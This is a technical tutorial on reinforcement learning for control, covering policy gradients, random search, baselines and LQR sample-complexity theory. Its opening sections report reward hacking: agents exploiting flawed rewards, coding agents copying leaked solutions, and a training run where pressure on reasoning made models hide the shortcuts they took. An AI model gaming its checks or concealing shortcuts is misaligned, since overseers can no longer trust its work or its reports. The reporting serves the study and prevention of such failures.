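The best-known cases of programs exploiting flaws in a reward or an environment come from games and simulations before 2025. In 2016 researchers trained a program to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled in a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. In 2017 another team trained a robot gripper from people's judgements of video clips, and the gripper learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek from 2020, the hiders pushed ramps out through the walls, and the seekers rode on boxes because the simulator let them move without touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues point out that flaws in a reward and flaws in an environment usually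 need different repairs, although the boundary between them is fuzzy.

Similar failures still occur with current robots and methods. In early simulations of the Open Ant, policies earned high reward by jittering the feet rapidly. Errors in the simulated contact between foot and floor turned the jitter into forward motion, which the physical robot could not reproduce. Forward progress was a sensible thing to reward, so the fault lay in the simulator. Lupu and colleagues mention the jitter in passing and give no counts, and Bora's results come from one training seed in simulation, so neither report shows how common such failures are.

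*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) provides more controlled evidence from an experiment with a planted flaw. A simulated robot arm could corrupt its reward by staying in a particular region. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this, but TD3, an off-policy algorithm, consistently found the flaw once the arm's target happened to fall inside the region during training. A policy that behaves well early in training may therefore just not have come across the flaw yet.

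### The same problem in language models

Policy-gradient methods also train language models, often with a reward of 1 for an answer that a checker marks correct and 0 otherwise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out which function of p, the probability of a correct answer to a question, each method maximises. REINFORCE maximises p itself. Methods that train only on the correct samples maximise a function close to log p, and GRPO, a popular algorithm that divides by the spread of the rewards, maximises one close to 2 arcsin √p. On a hard question with p = 0.01, a small gain in p counts about 100 times as much under the logarithm as under REINFORCE, and about 10 times as much under GRPO as under REINFORCE. All three functions rise with p, so a model able to answer every question correctly has the same optimum under each, and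 Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another function to plain p. Changing the function also does not correct for a checker that accepts wrong answers.

In one training run reported in *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents copied leaked solutions in 12% of all attempts but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. Such shortcuts can become harder to detect if training also acts on the model's written reasoning. Google found this in a small training run that was not part of any production model, according to results from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of them in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions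 stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

### Checking for what the reward missed

Designers can run some checks before training. They can script bad behaviours, such as standing still, shuffling back and forth or falling at once, and add up the reward each one earns. If any earns more than doing the task, the reward needs changing. Lupu and colleagues tested their simulator by sending rapid commands to the motors and watching whether the robot slid across the floor. They then changed the softness and damping of the simulated contacts to prevent sliding.

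During training, it helps to record quantities the reward leaves out, such as joint angles, contact forces and motor temperatures. A plot of the waist angle in Bora's humanoid would have shown a flat line at 45°. Bora recommends including every joint the policy controls in the reward, and eventually gave the waist a commanded angle to follow.

The average tracking error can be low even when a robot fails its task. Bora also trained the humanoid to lift one leg. At each of seven checks, a program made the motion larger if the tracking error, averaged over all the joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (14°). The average was only about 4°, so the program made the motion larger every time. But the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59°, and both feet stayed on the ground. A rule against falling did not help, because a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely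 to fall.

A separate measure of foot height was also misleading. It read 61–69% of its target during training, but only because the random variation that PPO adds to actions was tipping the foot onto its toe. Without that variation, the foot did not rise at all. Bora addressed this by testing the policy without the variation and counting a lift only when the foot carried less than 1 newton.

With a separate measure of success like this, the designer can find rollouts that earned a high reward but failed the task, and watch them, preferably from more than one angle, given what the gripper learned to do. The cause of the failure may lie outside the reward. In the leg-lift task, the reference motion put the robot's centre of mass 0.21 m to the side of its supporting foot, so any robot that followed it would have toppled. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the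 exploration, and none of them worked. Tilting the supporting leg by about 20° fixed the reference, and the simulated robot then kept its raised foot off the ground for the whole motion by replaying the reference with no learned correction.

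## Estimating from trials how to change the policy

Gradient descent on the LQR cost reaches the optimum when the algorithm has the exact gradient, but a model-free algorithm has only rollouts and their costs, so it has to vary something and observe how the cost changes. REINFORCE and the algorithms derived from it add random noise to the actions. Random search instead changes the policy's parameters and runs each changed policy without adding noise to the actions.

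### Adding noise to the actions

Write θ for the policy's parameters, τ for a whole rollout and C(τ) for its total cost. In state x the policy now draws its action u from a probability distribution π_θ(u | x), for example a bell curve centred on −kx. The probability of a rollout is then a product over its steps:

p_θ(τ) = p(x₀) · Πₜ π_θ(uₜ | xₜ) · p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ)

The expected cost J(θ) is the average of C(τ) under these probabilities. Changing θ leaves the cost of any particular rollout alone and changes only how likely that rollout is, so

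∇J(θ) = ∫ C(τ) ∇p_θ(τ) dτ

This is not yet an average that rollouts can estimate, because the integral no longer weights each rollout by its probability. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log p = ∇p / p, restores the weight:

∇J(θ) = ∫ C(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) · p_θ(τ) dτ = E [ C(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) ]

The logarithm also turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and for the system's response do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero and they drop out. What remains is

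∇J(θ) = E [ C(τ) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(uₜ | xₜ) ]

The designer wrote the policy, so they can compute every ∇log π without a model. The system still determines which states and costs occur, but the algorithm needs no equations describing the system. The cost function does not have to be differentiable either, so it can include a fixed penalty for falling over.

Statisticians call ∇log π the *score function*, which is unrelated to the score of a rollout. For the one-state system xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ with u = −kx + σe, where e is standard normal noise, the score function is −ex/σ. REINFORCE runs one rollout, computes −C(τ) Σₜ eₜxₜ/σ, moves k a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

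The policy is random because the algorithm needs it to be. *The Policy of Truth*, a 2018 blog post by Recht that gives this derivation, points out that a random policy is never better than the best deterministic one. If the reward falls by the squared distance from a target action, noise with standard deviation σ on each of d actions lowers the reward by σ²d on average, even when the policy aims exactly at the target. The engineer can switch the noise off after training, though the policy was tuned with it on.

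### Changing the parameters

Random search treats the rollout as a black box that takes in a gain matrix K and returns a cost. Let d be the number of gains, U a random direction of length 1, and r the size of the change. The *one-point* estimate of the gradient uses a single rollout:

g = (d / r) · J(K + rU) · U

The *two-point* estimate compares two rollouts, with the gains changed in opposite directions:

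g = (d / 2r) · [ J(K + rU) − J(K − rU) ] · U

The factor d is there because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient.

In the one-state system, k can only be moved up or down. If k = 0.7, just below the optimum of 0.703, and r = 0.1, rollouts long enough to measure the full cost give 1.802 at k = 0.8 and 1.813 at k = 0.6. A one-point estimate is therefore +18.0 or −18.1, depending on the direction drawn, while the mean of the two is −0.056. The standard error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of estimates, so it takes about 105,400 rollouts to reduce it to 0.056, and even then the sign of the average is not certain. The two-point formula gives −0.056 from two rollouts.

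The true slope is −0.023. Both formulas estimate the slope of a smoothed cost, which is the average cost over gains within r of the current one, and here the smoothing more than doubles the slope. This bias does little harm, because a search that follows the smoothed slope settles at a gain of 0.708, where the cost is less than 0.0001 above the minimum. Reducing r to 0.01 removes nearly all of the bias but makes the one-point estimates ten times as large, about ±177, and raises the number of rollouts needed to about 60 million.

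Two rollouts are enough here only because the policy has a single gain and there is no noise. In a policy with 100 parameters, each comparison measures the slope along just one direction, and it takes about 100 comparisons to reduce the error to the size of the gradient.

Differences in the starting state also cause error. Suppose each rollout of the one-state system starts randomly at either 0.9 or 1.1. If both rollouts of a pair share the same starting state, the sign of the estimate is always right. If each starting state is drawn separately, the estimate can be −3.7 or +3.6, because the starting state affects the cost far more than the change in gain does, and the engineer needs about 4,100 rollouts.

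Cutting rollouts short can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Over three steps, the cost at k = 0.6 is 1.785 instead of 1.813, while the cost at k = 0.8 hardly changes. The two-point estimate becomes +0.079, so descent moves the gain away from the optimum. Li, Kounatidis and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Robustness of Derivative-free Methods for Linear Quadratic Regulator* that the search still gets within any chosen distance of the optimal cost if such errors in the gradient are small enough. The permitted error shrinks with the square root of that distance, so a result ten times as close needs gradients about three times as accurate.

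### Baselines

The one-point estimates are large because they multiply the whole cost by the random direction. About 1.8 of that cost is the same whichever way the gain moves, and only the difference of 0.011 between the two costs shows how the gain affects the cost. A *baseline* is a number that the algorithm subtracts from every cost before multiplying. In the one-state system, a baseline b changes the upward estimate by −b/r and the downward one by +b/r, so their mean stays the same.

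| Estimate at k = 0.7, r = 0.1 | Values of a single estimate | Rollouts until the standard error equals the mean |
|---|---|---|
| One-point, with 10 added to every cost | +118.0 or −118.1 | 4.5 million |
| One-point | +18.0 or −18.1 | 105,400 |
| Two-point, separate random starts | between −3.7 and +3.6 | 4,100 |
| One-point, minus the cost at k = 0.7 | +0.28 or −0.40 | 37 |
| Two-point, same start | −0.056 | 2 |

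Measuring the cost of the present policy with one extra rollout cuts the number from 105,400 to 37. The best baseline would be the average of the two perturbed costs, and subtracting it turns the one-point formula into the two-point one. Adding a constant to the cost has the opposite effect. Recht estimates that subtracting a million from rewards between 0 and 1 slows the algorithm a millionfold without changing which policy is best.

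The same subtraction works for noise in the actions. For any baseline b that does not depend on the action,

E [ b ∇log π_θ(u | x) ] = b ∫ ∇π_θ(u | x) du = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline may depend on the state, which makes it more useful here than a single number. The same identity lets the algorithm discard costs from before an action, since the action cannot have affected them.

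The usual choice of baseline is the value function V(x), the expected total cost from state x onwards under the present policy. Write Q(x, u) for the expected total when the first action is u and the policy takes over afterwards. The difference

A(x, u) = Q(x, u) − V(x)

is the *advantage* of the action. With costs, a negative advantage means that the action was better than the policy's usual behaviour; with rewards, a positive one does. The policy gradient becomes

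∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ A(xₜ, uₜ) ∇log π_θ(uₜ | xₜ) ]

In the one-state system at x = 1, the policy with k = 0.7 takes the action −0.7 and has a value of 1.774. Taking −0.6 or −0.8 for one step instead raises the total to 1.803 or 1.800. The advantages are about 0.030 and 0.026, so the algorithm multiplies its noise by a few hundredths instead of about 1.8.

In practice the algorithm has to learn V from data, so its estimate will be somewhat wrong. A wrong baseline leaves the gradient unbiased but reduces the variance less than it could. But if the algorithm also uses its critic to replace costs it has not yet measured, as PPO and SAC do in different ways, the critic's errors can bias the gradient.

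### How the number of rollouts grows

Malik, Pananjady and colleagues (2018), in *Derivative-Free Methods for Policy Optimization*, worked out how many rollouts random search needs to bring an LQR cost within ε of the optimum. The number grows as 1/ε² with one-point estimates, apart from logarithmic factors, and as 1/ε with two-point estimates. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many rollouts with one-point estimates, but about ten times as many with two-point estimates. One-point search has to shrink r near the optimum to limit the smoothing bias, and a smaller r increases the variance of its estimates, whereas the variance of two-point estimates stays bounded.

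Their two-point result requires both rollouts to start from the same random state. An engineer can arrange this in a simulator, but it is hard on a real machine, where nobody can put a robot back in exactly the same position or repeat a gust of wind.

*Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2024) achieves the 1/ε rate without paired starts. Its algorithm runs the deterministic policy up to a randomly chosen step, adds noise to that one action, then continues with the policy unperturbed. It multiplies the cost from that step onwards by the noise, as REINFORCE does, and makes smaller policy updates as the search proceeds. In LQR the cost is exactly quadratic in any single action, so this estimate has no smoothing bias however large the noise. The noise can therefore stay the same size near the optimum, whereas one-point search in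 the parameters has to reduce it. The proof requires a stabilising starting policy and a discount factor close to 1, and its guarantee holds only with constant probability.

### The dispute over random search

The two kinds of estimate are more closely related than their derivations suggest. Applying the log-probability identity to Gaussian noise e on the parameters gives J(θ + σe) · e/σ, which is the one-point formula in slightly different notation. REINFORCE applies the same identity to a long sequence of actions, then uses the policy's equations to convert the result into a change of parameters. In *The Policy of Truth*, Recht called policy gradient "random search dressed up in mathematical symbols and lingo" and argued that wherever it succeeds, a much simpler algorithm will do as well or better.

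Some evidence already supported his view. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) had reported that a form of random search rivalled standard methods on Atari games and simulated robots. However, its policies were neural networks, and its algorithm included several refinements. In *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht simplified the method further. They trained linear policies, each just a matrix of gains, on six locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

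Their *augmented random search* draws a set of random directions, runs two rollouts for each with the gains changed in opposite directions, and moves the gains along each direction in proportion to the difference in reward. It has three additions:

- It divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards just collected. On the humanoid, small changes to a good policy can cause an early fall, so rewards vary more as training goes on. Without this scaling the updates would eventually be a thousand times larger than at the start.
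- It rescales every component of the state by its running mean and standard deviation, so that a sensor reading between 90 and 100 does not swamp one between −1 and 1.
- It uses only the directions that produced the highest rewards and discards the rest.

The table shows the number of rollouts needed to reach a set reward, averaged over three random seeds. The natural gradient is a policy gradient that measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO.

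| Task | Reward to reach | Random search, scaled updates only | Random search, all three additions | Natural gradient, linear policy | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 427 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 89,493 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,430 | 10,240 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 392,000 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
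| Ant | 3,580 | 101,066 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | not reached | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

With all three additions, random search was the fastest of these methods on four of the six tasks. Its best humanoid policy earned an average reward of about 11,600, the highest reported at the time. With scaled updates alone, it was slower than at least one of the gradient methods on every task except Swimmer, and it never learned to control the humanoid. The success of the "simple" method in the title therefore depends a good deal on the state rescaling, which Recht says his students borrowed from deep reinforcement learning papers.

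Mania and colleagues chose the settings for each task to give the lowest count and took their competitors' figures from earlier papers. They acknowledged how much this can inflate a method's results. When they reran the chosen settings with 100 new seeds, the search succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the tasks and 20% of the time on Walker2d. They also removed the bonus for staying upright from the training reward but kept it when scoring the finished policies. Recht concluded that the benchmarks were easy. Walking is hard because of the contact between foot and floor, which MuJoCo smooths, and he doubted that even the best humanoid gait would work on a real robot.

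Recht's comparison on LQR needed a correction. He had tested the methods on a very simplified quadrotor, where policy gradient did badly. A reader, Pavel Christof, then suggested replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of its recent gradients. Neither man could get plain gradient descent to converge on the problem, but Recht confirmed in *Updates on Policy Gradients* that with Adam, policy gradient came close to random search, though it remained slightly worse. He had also fixed a bug in how his random search scaled its steps, so the new comparison differs from the old one in two respects.

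On the harder problem of the three heat sources, policy gradient with Adam did worse when Recht changed the random seed. Random search did better but still found many unstable controllers. Critics had told Recht that policy gradient without baselines and special solvers was a straw man. He answered that each addition brings more settings to tune, which makes it easier to fit a method to one small example.

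Vemula, Sun and Bagnell at Carnegie Mellon University accepted the MuJoCo result and asked when it should hold. In *Exploration in Action Space*, they proposed comparing the number of policy parameters with the number of action dimensions multiplied by the length of the rollout. On Walker2d, with six motors and 1,000 steps, noise in the actions searches a space of 6,000 dimensions. They put the parameter space at 17 dimensions, the size of the state, although a linear policy from 17 state variables to six motors has 102 gains. Either figure is far below 6,000, so the comparison favors searching over parameters.

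One test of the rule used an LQR problem with 100 state variables and one action. REINFORCE with Adam consistently needed fewer samples than random search for rollouts of up to 40 steps. The rule predicts that random search will start to need fewer samples at about 100 steps, but this happened only at 160, and by then the results of REINFORCE varied widely between seeds.

*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (2019), by the same three researchers, states the argument as bounds. To find a point where the squared slope is at most ε, random search over d parameters needs at most on the order of d²/ε³ samples. A method that perturbs a single p-dimensional action in each rollout of H steps needs at most on the order of p²H⁴/ε⁴. These are upper limits, so their ratio does not predict how much faster one method will be. Part of the gap arises because a method that perturbs actions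 cannot use paired rollouts in a noisy system. The algorithm cannot return to the same state halfway through a second rollout, so it has to use one-point estimates.

Experimental results matched the direction of the bounds. On Swimmer and Half-Cheetah, perturbing actions worked better with short rollouts, and perturbing parameters worked better with long ones, up to the 200 steps tested. REINFORCE beat random search at classifying handwritten digits, a task that required a single decision by a network with 21,840 parameters. But Vemula and colleagues compared basic versions of the methods, and adding a critic could change the result.

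Later work favours parameter noise more than the parameter count would suggest. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), which itself argues for parameter noise, reports that in the continuous-control literature, parameter changes held for a whole rollout have consistently matched or beaten action noise. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters using 30 perturbed copies per update, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters. Perhaps a model that has already learned a great deal needs to change in only a few directions, in which case the parameter count d overstates the difficulty.

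Random search is also widely used in model predictive control, as *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) notes. In this method, a controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions at every step. Random search finds the sequence through trials on the model instead of the machine.

### When the trial itself is unstable

A perturbed policy may not keep the system stable. In the one-state system, an engineer who perturbs k = 0.15 by r = 0.1 has to try gains of 0.05, which is unstable, and 0.25. Over 20 steps, the rollout at 0.05 has a cost of 59, compared with 3.8 at 0.25. The estimated slope is −276, and a step size of 0.01 would move the gain to 2.91, far above the stable limit of 2.1. On hardware, the machine may hit its limits before the rollout ends.

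Noise in the actions is safer in this respect if the system is linear. It disturbs the state but doesn't change A − BK, so a stable policy stays stable. With k = 0.7 and noise of 0.1 on every action, the state keeps fluctuating around zero by about 0.11. A walking robot is not linear, and a large enough disturbance can still knock it over.

Malik and colleagues had to address this danger in their proof, because an algorithm that leaves the stable set cannot return. They keep both r and the step size small enough that, with high probability, the excess cost never rises above ten times its starting value. The limits on both depend on properties of the system that a model-free algorithm does not know, and the theorem guarantees success with probability only slightly above three quarters.

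## Estimating the data needed and deciding whether to fit a model

Whether a model-free method is practical depends on how many steps it needs and how long each step takes. A robot that acts 50 times a second completes the 200,000 steps that SAC needed on Half-Cheetah in 67 minutes, but the same number of steps would take almost two years on a cooling plant that changes its settings every five minutes. An engineer can make this estimate before training and compare it with the data needed to fit a model and compute a controller from that model.

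For most tasks, no theory predicts how many steps of data are needed, but for LQR, theory shows how that number grows with the size of the system and the length of the rollouts, with or without a fitted model.

### The gap on a simple family of systems

Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared the two approaches on linear systems with n state variables and d inputs, where d is at most n:

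xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

The term wₜ is fresh random noise at each step. The cost of a rollout is the sum of the squared states over T steps, with no penalty on control effort. The system is stable without control, and the inputs can push the state in every direction in which A moves it. The best controller therefore cancels the predicted next state, so only the noise remains.

Each method gets N rollouts. The model-based method applies random inputs in all of them, estimates A and B by least squares, and computes the gains from the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. The model-free method is REINFORCE with a linear policy.

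Tu and Recht gave REINFORCE substantial help by setting its step sizes using a property of B that would be unavailable to a real algorithm, and by supplying exact baselines instead of learned ones. They analysed three versions. The simple baseline subtracts only the cost of the current state, which is nearly the same as having no baseline. The value baseline subtracts the exact value function. The advantage version replaces the measured costs with the exact advantage of each action.

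They measured the *excess cost*, which is the expected cost of the learned controller minus that of the best one. It eventually falls as 1/N for the fitted model and no faster than that for policy gradient, so the results concern the excess cost multiplied by N. The last column of the table evaluates each formula at n = 10, d = 2 and T = 100.

| Method | Type of bound | Excess cost × N scales as | Example |
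|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | at most | nd | 20 |
| Policy gradient, perfect advantage | at least | d²n | 40 |
| Policy gradient, exact value baseline | at least | Tdn² | 20,000 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | at least | T²dn³ | 20 million |

These numbers show how the data needed scales and are not rollout counts. Each formula leaves out a constant that depends on the noise, so 40 against 20 does not mean that policy gradient with a perfect advantage needs twice as many rollouts. The formulas are more useful for predicting how the data needed changes with the problem. For example, doubling the horizon leaves the first two rows unchanged, doubles the third and quadruples the fourth.

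The horizon does not appear in the fitted model's row because two effects cancel. A longer rollout provides more data for the fit, but it also has more steps where an error in the gains adds to the cost. With the simple baseline, a longer rollout mostly adds noise to the gradient estimate, because random costs from many later steps multiply the noise in each action.

The policy-gradient rows apply to a narrower group of systems, in which A shrinks the state along d directions and sets its other components to zero. For these systems, Tu and Recht also proved that any method using linear feedback with added noise has an excess cost of at least order nd/N, so no such method can improve on the fitted model by more than a constant factor.

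There is a similar gap in learning a critic. To estimate the value function of a fixed policy, an engineer can fit the closed-loop system and solve the Lyapunov equation, or fit the value function directly with least-squares temporal difference learning, a classical method. The direct method always has the larger squared error once the rollout is long enough. On one family of systems, its error grows as n³, compared with n² for the fitted model. Learning the perfect baselines in the table would therefore take data that the comparison does not count.

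The result has practical limits. It excludes the balancing robot, which is unstable on its own, and any task with a penalty on control effort. Tu and Recht chose these restrictions to ensure that policy gradient converges. The bounds apply as N becomes large, and they cover REINFORCE but not random search, PPO or SAC. Most importantly, the result assumes that the true system is linear, so the fitted model has the right form.

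### What a wrong model costs

Tu and Recht mention a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but eventually produce better controllers, because they are not affected by a model's errors. If a model's equations have the wrong form, no amount of data can correct them, and the controller computed from them is biased.

Suppose that in the one-state system each action takes effect a step late:

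xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ₋₁

An engineer who doesn't know about the delay applies independent random inputs and fits xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ. With enough data the fit gives a = 1.1 and b = 0, since the present action has no effect on the next state. Under this model, no controller can stabilise the system. Another engineer might take b = 1 from the motor's data sheet and compute 0.703, the best gain without the delay. On the delayed system, this gain gives a cost of 5.07. A model-free search over the gain uses measured costs, so it can find the best gain for the real system, about 0.45, which gives a cost of 3.55.

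When the engineer adds the previous action to the regression, the fit recovers the true equation. The controller computed from it also uses the previous action, which lowers the cost to 3.15. The model-free search avoided the bias in the earlier model, but it introduced another by restricting the policy to a single gain on the state, so the policy could not use the previous action.

A delay is easy to add to a model once somebody suspects it. Contact is harder to model, because small errors in the timing of a footfall can produce a very different motion. A model that predicts the next camera image has to predict thousands of pixels, most of which may be irrelevant to the task. In other systems, nobody knows which variables belong in the state. A model-free method still needs suitable observations in these cases, but it does not have to predict them.

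### Newer guarantees for model-free methods

Since 2019, theorists have proved much better bounds on the data needed for model-free LQR. Most of the improvement is in how the bounds depend on ε, the permitted excess cost. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (Song, Gros and Iannelli, 2025) reports that the first bounds for policy gradient descent grew as 1/ε⁴ and that later work reduced this to 1/ε.

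Their own method reaches 1/ε by regression. An LQR policy update needs only the products BᵀPB and BᵀPA, not A and B separately. Here P is the matrix that gives the future cost of the current policy. The algorithm estimates these products from single steps (a state, an action and the next state), using the fact that a state's value equals its immediate cost plus the expected value of the next state. The actions in the data do not have to come from the current policy, so every update can reuse the same data.

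Ordinary least squares gives a biased answer here, however much data there is. The regression needs the expected value of certain products of the next state's components, but the data contain only one noisy outcome for each step. Song and colleagues removed the bias by solving a minimisation and a maximisation together instead of using least squares.

On a simulated system with three states and three inputs, their method used 100 single-step samples. A version of random search used 280,000 and still converged more slowly. They also fitted A and B to the same 100 samples and computed the policy updates from the fitted model, which was the slowest of three methods in that test. This result is a counterexample to the idea that fitting a model always makes the best use of data, though it comes from one small system. Their method also needs the noise covariance, which certainty equivalence does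 not, and assumes that the experimenter can start the system from randomly drawn states.

Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that policy gradient training reaches the target and keeps every updated policy stable with probability 1 − δ, for any δ the engineer chooses. Earlier guarantees held with a fixed probability, or on average under the assumption that every policy during training stays stable. The number of interactions grows as 1/ε multiplied by powers of logarithms, including log(1/δ), so requiring a much smaller chance of failure adds fairly few interactions.

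An engineer could also raise a 75% chance of success by repeating the training. If the runs are independent, the chance that five all fail is about one in a thousand. But the policy may have become unstable during a failed run, so on hardware a guarantee that covers the whole run is more useful than the chance to try again.

Each update in Li and Xie's method uses only two short rollouts, whose length grows logarithmically with the accuracy required. Many earlier methods collected long rollouts or large batches to estimate the gradient accurately before changing the policy. As with other two-point estimates, both rollouts must start from the same state. The analysis assumes that the system has no noise after the start.

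Neither result closes the gap that Tu and Recht found. The fitted model's excess cost already fell as 1/N, so it needed order 1/ε rollouts, and the difference was in the factor multiplying 1/N. Song and colleagues avoid the horizon factor by learning from single steps, but they do not state how their bound depends on the number of states and inputs. The constant in Li and Xie's bound grows with the square of the number of gains. Ten states and two inputs give 20 gains and therefore a factor of 400, and one term in the proof is also multiplied by 6,144. These are upper bounds, so the true requirement may be much smaller.

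Li and Xie note that fitting a model takes only a constant number of interactions in their noise-free setting. With ten states and two inputs, each row of [A B] has twelve unknowns, so twelve sufficiently varied steps determine both matrices exactly, whatever ε is.

A gap of this kind can be avoided in some problems. When there are finitely many states and actions, and a simulator can start from any state and action, the fitted-model approach needs the least possible data up to logarithmic factors, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Q-learning, a model-free method that learns a value for each action in each state, can need 1/(1 − γ) times as much, which is a factor of 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that a variance-reduction technique removes this factor. But Tu and Recht cite a specially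 constructed family of problems in which any model-free algorithm needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon, while a model-based algorithm needs only a polynomial amount.

In *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient for Log-Growth Control*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a one-state system in which the strength of each action varies at random. They found that, as the permitted error shrinks, the amount of data needed grows at the same rate for policy gradient as for a controller computed from a fitted noise distribution. However, their policy-gradient method also estimates the noise distribution, so the result gives little evidence about learning without a model.

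### Systems that need more data with any method

The number of states and inputs can be a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose an engineer overestimates the effect of the action by 0.05 in a one-state system with a weak motor, xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + 0.1uₜ. The resulting controller has a control cost about 2.7 higher than that of the best controller. When the true effect is 1 instead of 0.1, the same error adds only 0.001. Both systems have one state and one input, but the first needs a far more accurate estimate.

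Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022) proved in *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* that poor control over an unstable motion makes policy gradient estimates noisy, whichever algorithm computes them. In their simulations, estimates from a fitted model and from random search both became erratic as the effect of the action approached zero. They also give a family of stable systems in which an input acts on one end of a chain of n states. The gradient error in these systems is at least of order 4ⁿ divided by the square root of the number of steps, so each extra state multiplies the data needed for a given accuracy by about 16.

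Incomplete observations can make the problem worse. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, derived a lower limit on the excess cost for any algorithm that turns a fixed set of N rollouts into a linear controller. If N is large enough, the worst-case excess cost over systems close to the true one is at least

¼ · trace(H F⁻¹) / N

The matrix H measures how strongly errors in the system's parameters raise the cost, and F measures how much information a rollout gives about those parameters. A poorly known parameter does little harm if the cost hardly depends on it. The fitted model's excess cost approaches the same expression with ½ in place of ¼, so in the long run no other method can do much better. Giving a policy its recent observations as extra inputs, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, does not avoid the limit.

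One example has two states and a single sensor. A number σ sets both the variance of the sensor noise and the weight on control effort. Learning gets harder as σ shrinks, even though the sensor is more accurate and control effort is penalized less. H grows as σ^(−3/2), while F stays roughly constant for a fixed exploration policy, so reducing σ by a factor of 100 multiplies the data needed by about 1,000. The best controller for small σ operates close to the edge of stability, where a small error in the estimated effect of the input greatly worsens performance.

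For such systems, better experiments or a change to the machine should be tried before a different learning algorithm. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing exploratory inputs that reveal the parameters that most affect the control cost. Installing a stronger motor or moving a sensor may reduce the data needed more than better experiments or a different algorithm would.

### Comparisons on nonlinear tasks

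For nonlinear systems and neural-network policies, the evidence comes from benchmarks instead of bounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that methods with a learned model outperform model-free ones when interaction is scarce or expensive. Its examples include control from camera images, which weakens the argument that images are too hard to model. The successful methods, such as PlaNet and Dreamer, predict a compact summary of the image instead of relying on predictions of every pixel.

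Whether model-free or model-based methods perform better also depends on the benchmark. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) describes TD7, a model-free method, as near the state of the art on five MuJoCo locomotion tasks. It describes TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, as near the state of the art on 23 robotics tasks from the DeepMind Control suite.

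Some recent methods combine model-based and model-free learning. They learn to predict the system's response but don't plan from the predictions. Instead, the predictions shape the features that a critic uses to estimate the score, and the policy learns from the critic as in a model-free method. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) introduces one such method, DR.Q. Its average return was higher than those of two model-free methods, by 15.5% over SimBaV2 on hard tasks from the DeepMind Control suite and by 58.9% over FoG on simulated humanoids with hands.

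These percentages compare scores, so they do not show how much data the learned features saved, although the paper also reports faster learning on many tasks. The methods differ in other ways, and some of the competitors' results come from earlier papers. DR.Q also scored 26.8% higher than MR.Q on image-based tasks, even though MR.Q already learned features by prediction, so the details of a method can matter as much as whether it includes a model.

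### Choosing an approach

The theory supports fitting a model when a simple one is accurate. The case for model-free learning is strongest when no such model exists or when data are very easy to collect. The table gives a starting point for common situations.

| Situation | Approach to try first |
|---|---|
| The system is close to linear where it operates, and steps on the real system are slow or costly | Fit a model and compute the controller |
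| An existing controller has only a few gains to tune | Bayesian optimisation on the real system |
| A good simulator exists, but contact makes it hard to compute a controller from the equations | Model-free training in the simulator |
| The system is nonlinear, no good simulator exists, and data are expensive | A learned model combined with a learned policy |
| Nobody can write a suitable model, and trials are cheap and safe | Model-free training on the real system |

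Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how the cost depends on the gains and uses it to choose which gains to try next. It does not fit a model of the system. Schoellig and colleagues list it as a method that needs few trials, run directly on hardware, but it suits controllers with few adjustable values.

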